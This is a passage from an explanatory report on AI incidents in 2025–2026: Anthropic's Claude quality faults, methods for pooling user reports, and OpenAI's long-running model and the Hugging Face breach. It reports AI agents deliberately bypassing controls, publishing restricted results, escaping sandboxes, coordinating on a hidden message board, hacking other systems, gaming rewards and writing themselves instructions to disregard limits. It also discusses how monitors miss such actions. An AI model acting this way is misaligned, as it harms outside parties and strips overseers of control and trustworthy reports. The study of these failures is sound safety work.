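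Anthropic told users about the faults in stages. In a notice of 9 September, which Willison quoted at the time, it said that two faults were resolved and that the second had affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the list in the status-page notices titled *Model output quality* (2025). Users who had started trusting Opus 3 again because the first notice omitted it had done so too early.

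### Claude Code in 2026

In January 2026, a fault in the Claude Code harness provided an early test of the new arrangements. The harness is the software that surrounds the model and manages its instructions, memory and tools. A member of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that the fault was introduced on 26 January and had been found and reversed by 28 January.

By then, outsiders had begun measuring performance themselves. *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, a forum post by qwesr123, pointed to a MarginLab tracker that showed a statistically significant fall of about 4% in a month. The tracker ran 50 programming tasks a day. At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 points for one day's score, 5 for a week's and 2.5 for a month's. The tracker's author acknowledged on Hacker News that the daily results were not very useful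 and that the weekly ones were more sensitive. A two-day fault could hardly explain the whole decline, since lowering the monthly average by four points would require a 60-point drop on both days.

A longer episode followed in the spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced weeks of complaints to three changes in the company's products. The changes did not affect the underlying models or the service that outside developers use.

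- On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model thinks before it answers. Users had complained that the program seemed to freeze, and internal tests suggested that the lower setting was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.
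- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program went on clearing it at every turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster. Engineers fixed it on 10 April.
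- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually to 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When engineers later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the line on 20 April.

Comparing the dates gives little sign that the 2025 changes shortened detection.

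| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters and broken code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Wrong choice of tokens, Haiku 3.5 | 25 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 10 |
| Wrong choice of tokens, Opus 3 | 25 August 2025 | 12 September 2025 | 18 |
| Claude Code harness fault | 26 January 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 2 |
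| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Reasoning cleared at every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Limit on length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

Anthropic withdrew the length limit quickly partly through luck, since an investigation was already under way when it introduced the limit. Eight intervals are too few to show a trend. Anthropic kept the lower effort setting for so long partly because it first tried to make the setting easier to see and change.

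Most of the 2025 repairs dealt with the servers. Continuous server tests can show that the model responds properly to what it receives, but in 2026 Claude Code was sending it the wrong things: a lower effort setting, a history with the reasoning missing, and a harmful instruction. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the servers were working properly. The evaluations developed in 2025 may have helped, though the company does not credit them.

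The reasoning bug went undetected through human and automated code review, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic promised that more staff would use the exact version customers get. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to add a trial period and gradual release for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. If engineers cannot skip these tests, they are a release gate for prompts.

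Anthropic also gave the faulty code to its AI reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but the engineers already knew the code contained a serious bug, and they did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on working code.

A customer can avoid the privacy problem by analysing their own records. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions on 2 April. The head of Claude Code thanked her on Hacker News and explained that one recent change had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen without reducing it. Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic later identified. Anthropic's account doesn't establish whether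 something else had gone wrong or she was mistaken about the date.

### How users took the two accounts

Many people welcomed the detail in the 2025 account, including Willison, though he thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had suffered. Kellogg (2025) also appreciated the detail in *Anthropic full postmortem* but called it "the minimum level of transparency".

The detail also let people compare the account with their own experience, which a general apology would not have allowed. In the Hacker News thread *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), one person who used Claude Code through an employer said the tiny error rate on Google's cloud service matched what they had seen. Another worked out that the servers for long conversations must do worse on short ones.

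Users reacted more angrily to the 2026 account. They had suspected for weeks that Anthropic was making Claude worse to save money, and Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes one who could no longer "trust anything it does". LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that users had assumed they were causing the problem themselves, and that developers need information during an incident more than an explanation weeks later. Willison noted that the complaints had turned out to be based on real problems. Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits as compensation and opened a social media account to explain product decisions.

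Some of the distrust is understandable. In 2025 Anthropic said that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in 2026 it said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet in March it had knowingly chosen a default setting that was slightly less capable in its own tests. It told users about this in a message inside the program, and the model itself had not changed, so the statements are literally consistent. But the distinction between a model and its settings matters little to a programmer who gets a worse answer.

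These reactions come from people who chose to post, and neither account measures how much users relied on Claude before or after the faults. The user who stopped trusting everything probably rejected some good work, while those who blamed themselves may have accepted some bad work. A notice can reduce both errors if it is specific enough. After the April account, for instance, a programmer could recheck work from sessions they had resumed between 26 March and 10 April after a long break.

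### Pooling individual reports

Anthropic had plenty of complaints in August 2025 but no good way to find the patterns in them. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Berkeley researchers Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an administrator pools the reports over time, and a pattern defined in advance triggers action. The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator. The researchers know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

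Their comparison of two US databases shows why pooling reports matters. The consumer finance regulator sends each complaint to the bank it is about, and the bank must respond. As far as the researchers know, patterns in those complaints have not led to enforcement or new laws. Health agencies instead search reports about vaccines for side effects that appear unusually often, and have found several this way.

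Social media also pools complaints, since popular posts show that many people share a problem. Dai and colleagues suggest this helped in the ChatGPT case because the flattery made for funny posts. A fault in how one older model picks tokens is much less likely to become a popular joke.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that compares a group's share of reports with its share of all use. Suppose 20% of Claude's use goes through one platform, and 40 of the 100 complaints Anthropic receives in a week come from that platform. If the platform were no worse than the others and its customers were no quicker to complain, it should account for only about 20.

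For a single comparison planned in advance, 28 complaints would already be significant at the usual 5% level, and the chance of 40 or more is about 1 in 280,000. But a developer who checks after every report has many chances to be misled by a random cluster. The researchers' test therefore sets a higher threshold, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often anyone looks. In one version, the threshold after *t* reports is

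βμ*t* + ½√(2.07 *t* ln(*k*(2 + log₂ *t*)²/α))

where μ is the group's share of use, β is the degree of overrepresentation that the developer will tolerate, *k* is the number of groups it is watching, and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. With μ = 0.2, β = 1, *k* = 1, α = 0.05 and *t* = 100, the threshold is 39.5, so 40 complaints just raise the alarm. If the developer is watching three platforms, the threshold rises to 40.9. It would then have to wait for about ten more complaints in the same proportions.

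Dai and colleagues tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided patients into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2. A related version of the test singled out men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which would have been by 23 March 2021. Published studies identified young men as the most affected group only later. But the researchers had the advantage of knowing which illness to look for.

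An alarm shows that a group is overrepresented among the reports, but the group may not be suffering more faults. If customers on the platform complain twice as readily as average about the same problems, they will send 40 of the 100 complaints even when nothing is wrong with the platform. Developers can allow for this by assuming a limit on how readily a group reports harm. If the test establishes that a group is overrepresented by a factor of at least 1.75, and its ratio of reports to actual harm is at most 1.25 times the average, its true risk is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 ÷ 1.25). Developers cannot tell from the reports alone whether the assumed limit is right.

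The test also assumes that people report independently. If every original complaint prompts three copies from the same platform, 100 complaints represent only 25 separate experiences. Of these, 10 come from the suspect platform, against an expected 5. The chance of seeing 10 or more in a single comparison is about 1 in 58, which is far too high to meet the threshold for repeated checks.

People can copy earlier complaints without malice. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes a wave of claims in November 2026 that Claude was secretly sabotaging customers' work. An artist read such posts, examined his own project and decided that they were true. The head of Keeper, a dating company, then asked a Google model to check his code for sabotage by Anthropic's models, which was a leading question, and the model reported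 some. Anthropic disputes the claims, and nobody has proved that Claude intended any harm.

Even so, if Keeper's timeline is correct, there was a real failure, because Claude deleted members' stated preferences about skin tone after a manager had said to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy. Good triage would separate what happened from the theory about why, and count Keeper's report as one event however many people repeat it.

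Pooling also depends on what the report form records. The reasoning bug of March 2026 affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so reports that didn't record idle time could not have revealed the pattern. People also have to submit reports, and they may not know that they can or may find it too much trouble.

A developer that runs its own reporting program can add technical details to each report and repair the AI system, but it can also ignore or conceal an embarrassing result. An outside administrator has less reason to conceal anything, but often struggles to find lasting funding and seldom knows how much each group uses the AI system, which the test requires. For example, an independent group could have collected complaints about Claude in August 2025, but only Anthropic could have looked up which server had answered each request.

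## OpenAI's long-running model: paused, retested and restored, 2026

A developer can gather reports more easily when its own staff are the only users. In 2026 OpenAI gave some employees a new model built to work alone for very long periods. The company paused access after seeing behaviour that its tests had not captured, changed the model and its safeguards, and then let a limited group use it again. The main account is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026.

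About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

### Limited use and the pause

To finish its tasks, the model sometimes acted outside the limits OpenAI had set, and in one case it published results it was supposed to share only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results, and pausing the model could prevent more incidents, but outsiders had already seen the results, and six later record entries in a public contest cited them.

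OpenAI says that limited, monitored use let it find the problems before more people had access. It does not say whether a monitor or a staff member noticed them first.

The earlier tests missed the behaviour partly because earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, whereas the new one often kept trying. Longer tasks also give a model more chances to go wrong. If a model had a 0.1% chance of breaking a limit at each step (an invented figure), the chance of at least one break would be 2% over 20 steps and 86% over 2,000. Tests written for short tasks would mostly miss such a fault, however realistic each step was.

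### How an incident becomes a test

OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. It argues that such tests should match real use in the kind and length of task, but doesn't explain how it built its own. A hypothetical example shows what this work involves.

A museum asks an AI agent to correct 8,000 entries in its online catalogue overnight and to save every change as a draft for a curator to approve. Six hours in, the agent publishes 300 of the corrections itself.

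The engineers first save the starting conditions: the model version, the instructions, a copy of the catalogue, the agent's permissions and the record of the first six hours. A test that began with a fresh session might never reproduce the fault. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for chats, in which OpenAI researchers keep a real conversation up to a certain message and have the new model write the next reply.

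Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that may have changed since the original session. OpenAI rebuilt the workspace and had another AI model imitate the tools' responses for the tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September. A judge model then compared each replay with the original session to pick the real one. It picked the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

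Next, the engineers remove private data. They replace donors' names and addresses with invented ones of the same form, because deleting them could change the task.

They also vary the case by changing the museum to a library, running the session for three hours or ten, and rewording the curator's instruction. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) explains why testing one exact copy is not enough. Engineers can list and recheck the code paths in conventional software, but an agent in an open environment has a distribution of possible behaviours.

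Some of the variants don't need an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 336 public reports, compares real failures with a benchmark of attacks on agents and finds that the benchmark leaves out failures that involve no attacker. The museum's case is one of these. Such a registry can suggest what to test, but it can't give failure rates, because the public hears about only some incidents.

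A failure has to be defined by something an observer can check. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) recommends that reviewers write "modified the wrong file" rather than "failed to understand the task". Here, a run fails if the agent publishes any entry without approval. The engineers add some cases in which the curator has approved publication, so that a model can't pass by never publishing.

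Finally, they run the test on the old version as well as the new one. The old version won't repeat its mistake every time, so without those runs they would not know how much had improved. They use 30 variants in training the new version, hold 10 back, and run each variant 20 times. The results are invented too:

| Share of runs that failed | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 30 variants used in training | 25% | 1% |
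| 10 variants held back | 24% | 11% |

Failures fell by 96% on the variants used in training and by 54% on the others. The new version is better, but much of its apparent improvement comes from having been trained on some of the test variants.

The main objection to incident-derived tests is that a developer can fit a model to the failures it knows about without removing the tendency that produced them, which then shows up somewhere else. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues more generally that if a developer runs the same tests on many snapshots of a model and steers training until most of them pass, the released model is bound to pass, so passing is weak evidence that it will behave well.

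Holding variants back is only a partial solution. It exposed the overfitting in the museum's case, but all 40 variants came from one night's mistake. A model could learn never to publish without approval, pass all 40, and still delete the museum's photographs to free disk space. The held-back variants also become less useful as a test over time, because each time the engineers adjust the training in response to the results, they fit the model a little more closely to those variants, even though it never trains on them directly.

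### Training, monitoring and restored access

OpenAI had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, so it also trained the model to remember them better. It reports that this training kept the model aligned for longer.

The newsletter thezvi doubts that forgetting was the real problem, and one detail in OpenAI's account supports that doubt. In one incident the model wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was deliberately getting around a control, so it had evidently not forgotten the control. OpenAI mentions memory only as an example of its training changes and may have dealt with other causes too, but it does not identify a root cause.

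The new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions in a session, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. In the museum, an agent that exports the catalogue, opens an email account and attaches a file could be sending donors' addresses to a stranger. When the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including the actions taken and the monitor's interventions.

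The user often knows best what they asked for. But they want the task finished, and may know less than a security team about what the agent could have damaged.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have tried to end every process the model had permission to end if it had not timed out. Its outcome was minor, but as a near miss it deserves more attention than a low-severity rating suggests.

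OpenAI notes that the model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, because of randomness and imperfections in the rebuilt environment. The replay also mainly measured how well the safeguards caught unwanted actions. As thezvi points out, one would hope for a model that rarely attempts them.

OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. How reassuring this is depends on how much staff used the model. If they had run 200 sessions without a serious failure, the true rate of serious failures could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%. OpenAI did not publish the number of sessions, the dates of the pause, the number of incidents and tests, the scores before and after training, or the monitor's rate of false alarms. It also did not publish the score the model had to reach before staff could use it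 again, although the US guidance of October 2026 covers conditions for a restart.

OpenAI made the first safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt less. It says this did not weaken them, but outsiders cannot check that claim without knowing how many real problems and false alarms the monitor flagged before and after the tuning.

### Do past failures predict later ones?

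OpenAI says that doing better on the incident-derived tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no figures. It had also added a monitor and new user controls, so safer behaviour after the pause would not by itself show that the tests predicted how the model would behave in use. To show that, a developer would need to compare test scores for several versions with each version's rate of misbehaviour after release.

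Williams and colleagues compared two sets of predictions for ChatGPT, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. One set came from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other came from replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations through the new model.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the tests built from past failures, called Challenging Prompts, predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance. The replays predicted it 92% of the time. The comparison covers only forbidden content, such as disallowed sexual material, because OpenAI had no Challenging Prompts for other misbehaviour.

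The way engineers select such prompts probably explains part of the poor result. For example, two models might each misbehave in 1% of all conversations, but in partly different ones. If engineers collect prompts on which the old model failed and rerun both models on them, the old one might fail 60% of the time and the new one 30%. The new model would then look twice as good although it is no better overall. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in the Astra card, where it describes older models' weaker scores on a set of attack prompts as expected, because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

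For GPT-5.4, the only release where the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the outcome, the replays did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Their worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward in training without doing the task as intended. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. These results cover single replies in a chat, and long-running agents may be even harder to predict.

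Developers have good reason to use both methods. A test based on an incident can catch a serious failure that is too rare to appear in a random sample. Replays of ordinary use give a better estimate of how often failures occur, and can reveal ones nobody has seen before.

### What happened with the next model

Unlike the July account, the Astra card includes figures, though they come from different tests. One test followed the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI models. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, made a substantial attempt at the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never tried it.

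Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the breach, wrote that such falls to nearly zero seem "indicative of whack-a-mole", according to Transformer, a publication about AI. He suggested that OpenAI was covering up specific problems and leaving the underlying drives alone.

OpenAI clarified in the card on 9 September that it had not built training exercises to target this test or reproduce the breach, although it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It also wrote two tests only after Astra's training had ended, which guards against overfitting better than holding back variants of an old case. In one, a second AI model refused the agent permission to do something. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra in none. In the other, the agent met warnings or access restrictions in its working environment. Sol looked for a way past them in 64% of runs,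 and Astra in 19%.

So Astra's improvement extended beyond the tests that OpenAI could have trained it to pass, though it was smaller in a broader sample. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with each model, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol (0.135% of tasks) and 34 times for Astra (0.063%), a fall of 53%. But flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common.

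The best support for Greenblatt's worry comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that used recent real incidents to write its own test of whether a model stays within its task. The test simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra, which never failed OpenAI's incident-derived test, attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

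All of these results are less certain because models can recognise tests. Astra often considered that the institute's exercises might be simulated, so its attacks there may overstate what it would do outside a test. A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of test awareness in about half of Astra's runs at the highest effort, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. Such signs were less common in the replayed coding tasks, at 9.6% for Astra. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown them, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

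### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can catch failures that tests did not anticipate, but OpenAI's monitoring still had gaps after the July account. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the monitoring had focused on the uses OpenAI considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI widened the coverage and set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

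OpenAI also began requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests, and then go through a period of restricted use, before they become more widely available to its own staff as coding agents. This makes OpenAI's response to the incidents a routine step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that in September the company extended monitoring to outside customers whenever Astra uses tools. The overview also warns about relying on this monitoring, because it depends partly on Astra's written reasoning, which is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour.

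According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor for outside developers checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. OpenAI can block further steps only if the developer's connection to the model preserves the conversation in certain ways. With other connections, the developer can receive alerts but the agent carries on, and this monitor doesn't cover one older type of connection. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, a harmful action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation does not reverse the action.

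OpenAI tells developers that a flag means the agent's actions need review. It does not prove that the user broke a rule or that the agent disobeyed. An invented example shows why this caution is reasonable. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions contain a serious unwanted action, and the monitor flags 90 of them along with 0.5% of the harmless sessions. Only about 15% of the roughly 590 flags would be real, so treating every flag as proof would usually be wrong. Dismissing flags would also be a mistake, because the chance of a serious problem is only about 1 in 10,000 in a session without one. OpenAI's guidance does not give the real proportions, so users can hardly know how much a flag should lower their trust.

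OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises ordinary users to read the findings, compare them with what they wanted and check what the agent has recently done. They may continue a paused chat if they believe the actions were safe, and should leave it stopped if they can't tell. In some cases, such as on mobile or when a customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep no data, the chat ends without a detailed explanation, and users can only review the work themselves.

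The page describes the problem as an agent that may have misinterpreted instructions. That fits many cases, but in July OpenAI described a model that had knowingly bypassed a control. A user who reads only about misinterpretation may conclude that a clearer instruction would have prevented the problem, and restart the task with the same permissions.

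## Warnings missed before the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI's reporting rules since

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour about six weeks earlier, but the people deciding in July whether the tests could run did not know about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

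### What staff saw before the breach

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. Many of these agents were meant to work alone and offline, but they could install software from Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosted for that purpose. On 8 May, in a near miss, an agent that could not finish its task offline tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. Four days later, another agent left a file on Artifactory asking other agents for missing data. More agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

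OpenAI gives the later events in its technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, one team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | Traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue |
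| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Found the intrusion and took the service offline |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the breach |
| 19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's own servers | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July saying an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, the day it published its account of the long-running model, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were probably responsible and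 told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

### How the warnings stopped short

The alert of 27 June is the hardest to explain. A monitoring tool detected agents checking which machines on the network would respond to them. On-call staff traced the activity to the right hacking test and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines, but advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Their diagnosis was largely correct, but they had to judge for themselves how serious the activity was.

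A week later Artifactory failed. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response on 5 July did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. But a team had seen the board in late May, and on-call staff had described it in June.

The responders treated the July failure as a break-in and handled that part well. They removed the login credentials that the agents had been sharing, blocked the weak points they knew about, and on 6 July reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Rebuilding the service also happened to delete the message board. But none of this changed the models, and OpenAI had trained some of them while the board existed. Within three days of the rebuild, agents had found another way onto the internet and another way to leave messages.

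OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to causes that no repair to Artifactory could have removed. Training had rewarded some agents for cheating, and they rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the breach. If the leaders had known on 5 July that agents were pooling their work, they would have had a good reason to ask whether the agents would do it again by another route. They might still have restarted the tests, as the staff on call had let them run in June, but they would have known the most important fact when they decided.

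OpenAI says that agents can misbehave in ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising this misbehaviour may take several specialist teams. Its quick report to JFrog supports this explanation. Security teams are used to telling suppliers about flaws in their software, and OpenAI did so within a day. They had no such routine for a message board between agents. In late May no customer had lost data, and researchers who watch models cheat every day may have seen the message board as one more curious example.

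Still, this explains a slow response better than it explains the decision of 27 June, when security staff had already found the agents moving around the network. Fried and Sabin (2026) note in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told them that weak controls and unexpectedly fast progress were both to blame.

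OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in a shorter account published the same day it wrote "should". A commentator in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* had objected to the word "could" in the technical report, arguing that it ought to be "should". In the shorter account, OpenAI also named weaknesses in escalation as a contributing cause. It was still reviewing how staff had handled the early signals.

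The outside review could not settle who knew what and why they did not pass it on. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The sighting in May, the alert in June and the repairs of 5 July all came earlier. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account for an answer.

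OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It had not been running them on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the breach to make the monitors better at finding this behaviour, an advantage no monitor would have had in July. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody acted on the warning on 27 June.

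The new escalation protocol deals with that problem more directly. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. The list includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, which the team saw in May. The protocol will also set out which teams must take part and who may pause a run, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

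Some agents found the message board and refused to join in, and their refusals could also have served as warnings. One reasoned that the hacking was "clearly unethical". No monitor was reading the logs that recorded these refusals. A developer could give agents a channel for telling staff what they have seen, so that a refusal like this would reach staff as a report.

### Shutdowns, pauses and restarts

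OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after taking Artifactory offline. It had repaired the known flaws, but nothing required it to show that the models would behave differently. Agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight GMT.

The response on 19 July also began slowly. The alert arrived at 12:03, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a server. If responders had followed the 30-minute rule that OpenAI now applies to its most serious alerts, they would have paused the tests by 12:33, before the agents did either.

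OpenAI then widened its containment over ten days. On 20 July it blocked the hacking test altogether and removed Artifactory from the affected research environment. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models behind the breach. On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the main model involved, along with models derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down one more, little-used version. A developer that has decided to stop a model may not know everywhere it is running, and OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company.

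OpenAI placed more conditions on the later restarts. It approves each kind of work separately and requires network restrictions, monitoring and review. In August it also disclosed a pause in reinforcement learning for its newest models intended for release. According to thezvi, the pause lasted two weeks for Astra, while a larger training run for a future model stayed on hold. On 26 August OpenAI was still waiting for evidence from smaller experiments that the safeguards worked and the models were behaving before it resumed that run.

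It is hard to say how much of this was due to the breach. OpenAI attributes its stricter safeguards partly to the incident and separately to Astra's capabilities. Sam Altman told a journalist that the company was slowing down because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", and thezvi thinks this may have been the main reason. The pause in training suggests that OpenAI had come to see the breach as a problem with its models as well as its sandbox, since a sandbox flaw alone would have given it less reason to pause.

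### The episode OpenAI kept to itself

On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective published a report about a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in ten years before agents left roughly 17,000 posts on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode.

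OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks and had kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI's reasons for keeping quiet were that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web accepts that the distinction is real, since the Hugging Face breach had security consequences for another company and the wiki posts looked more like a research finding.

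But the warning in May had been missed because of the same gap. OpenAI's procedure for security incidents did not cover agents that misbehaved without causing an obvious security incident. That gap kept information from OpenAI's own leaders in May and from everyone else in the case of the wiki. Whether a law or a code that OpenAI had signed already required a report is a separate question. OpenAI said that neither it nor the field had a clear standard, and it promised to publish one.

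### The framework of 16 September

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* eleven days later. The company uses "misalignment" to mean behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The behaviour need not have harmed anyone, so the framework covers cases like the wiki as well as break-ins.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the three tracks on which they can place a case:

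- "Ready for disclosure" is for cases that need little more investigation. OpenAI aims to publish these within six business days.
- "Minor investigation" is for cases that need more technical work first, with a target of 12 business days.
- "Larger investigation" is for complex cases, such as those that involve other companies or need a wider safety review. OpenAI has set no fixed time for these.

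A published report describes the incident, any harm it caused and how OpenAI found it. OpenAI may issue a first notice before an investigation is complete and may withhold details for legal or security reasons. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

If these rules had existed in May, someone had flagged the message board on the 26th, and the teams had chosen the 12-day track, OpenAI would have aimed to publish a report by 11 June, a month before the breach. The leaders who handled the July failure could have read it, so writing for the public would also have solved a problem inside the company. But this depends on someone flagging the incident, and a person who sees a message board as a curiosity won't flag it under any framework.

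### The first six reports

OpenAI published six reports with the framework. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* goes through them one by one:

- An unreleased model of the Astra family added instructions to the summaries it wrote for itself during long tasks, telling itself to disregard its normal limits. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
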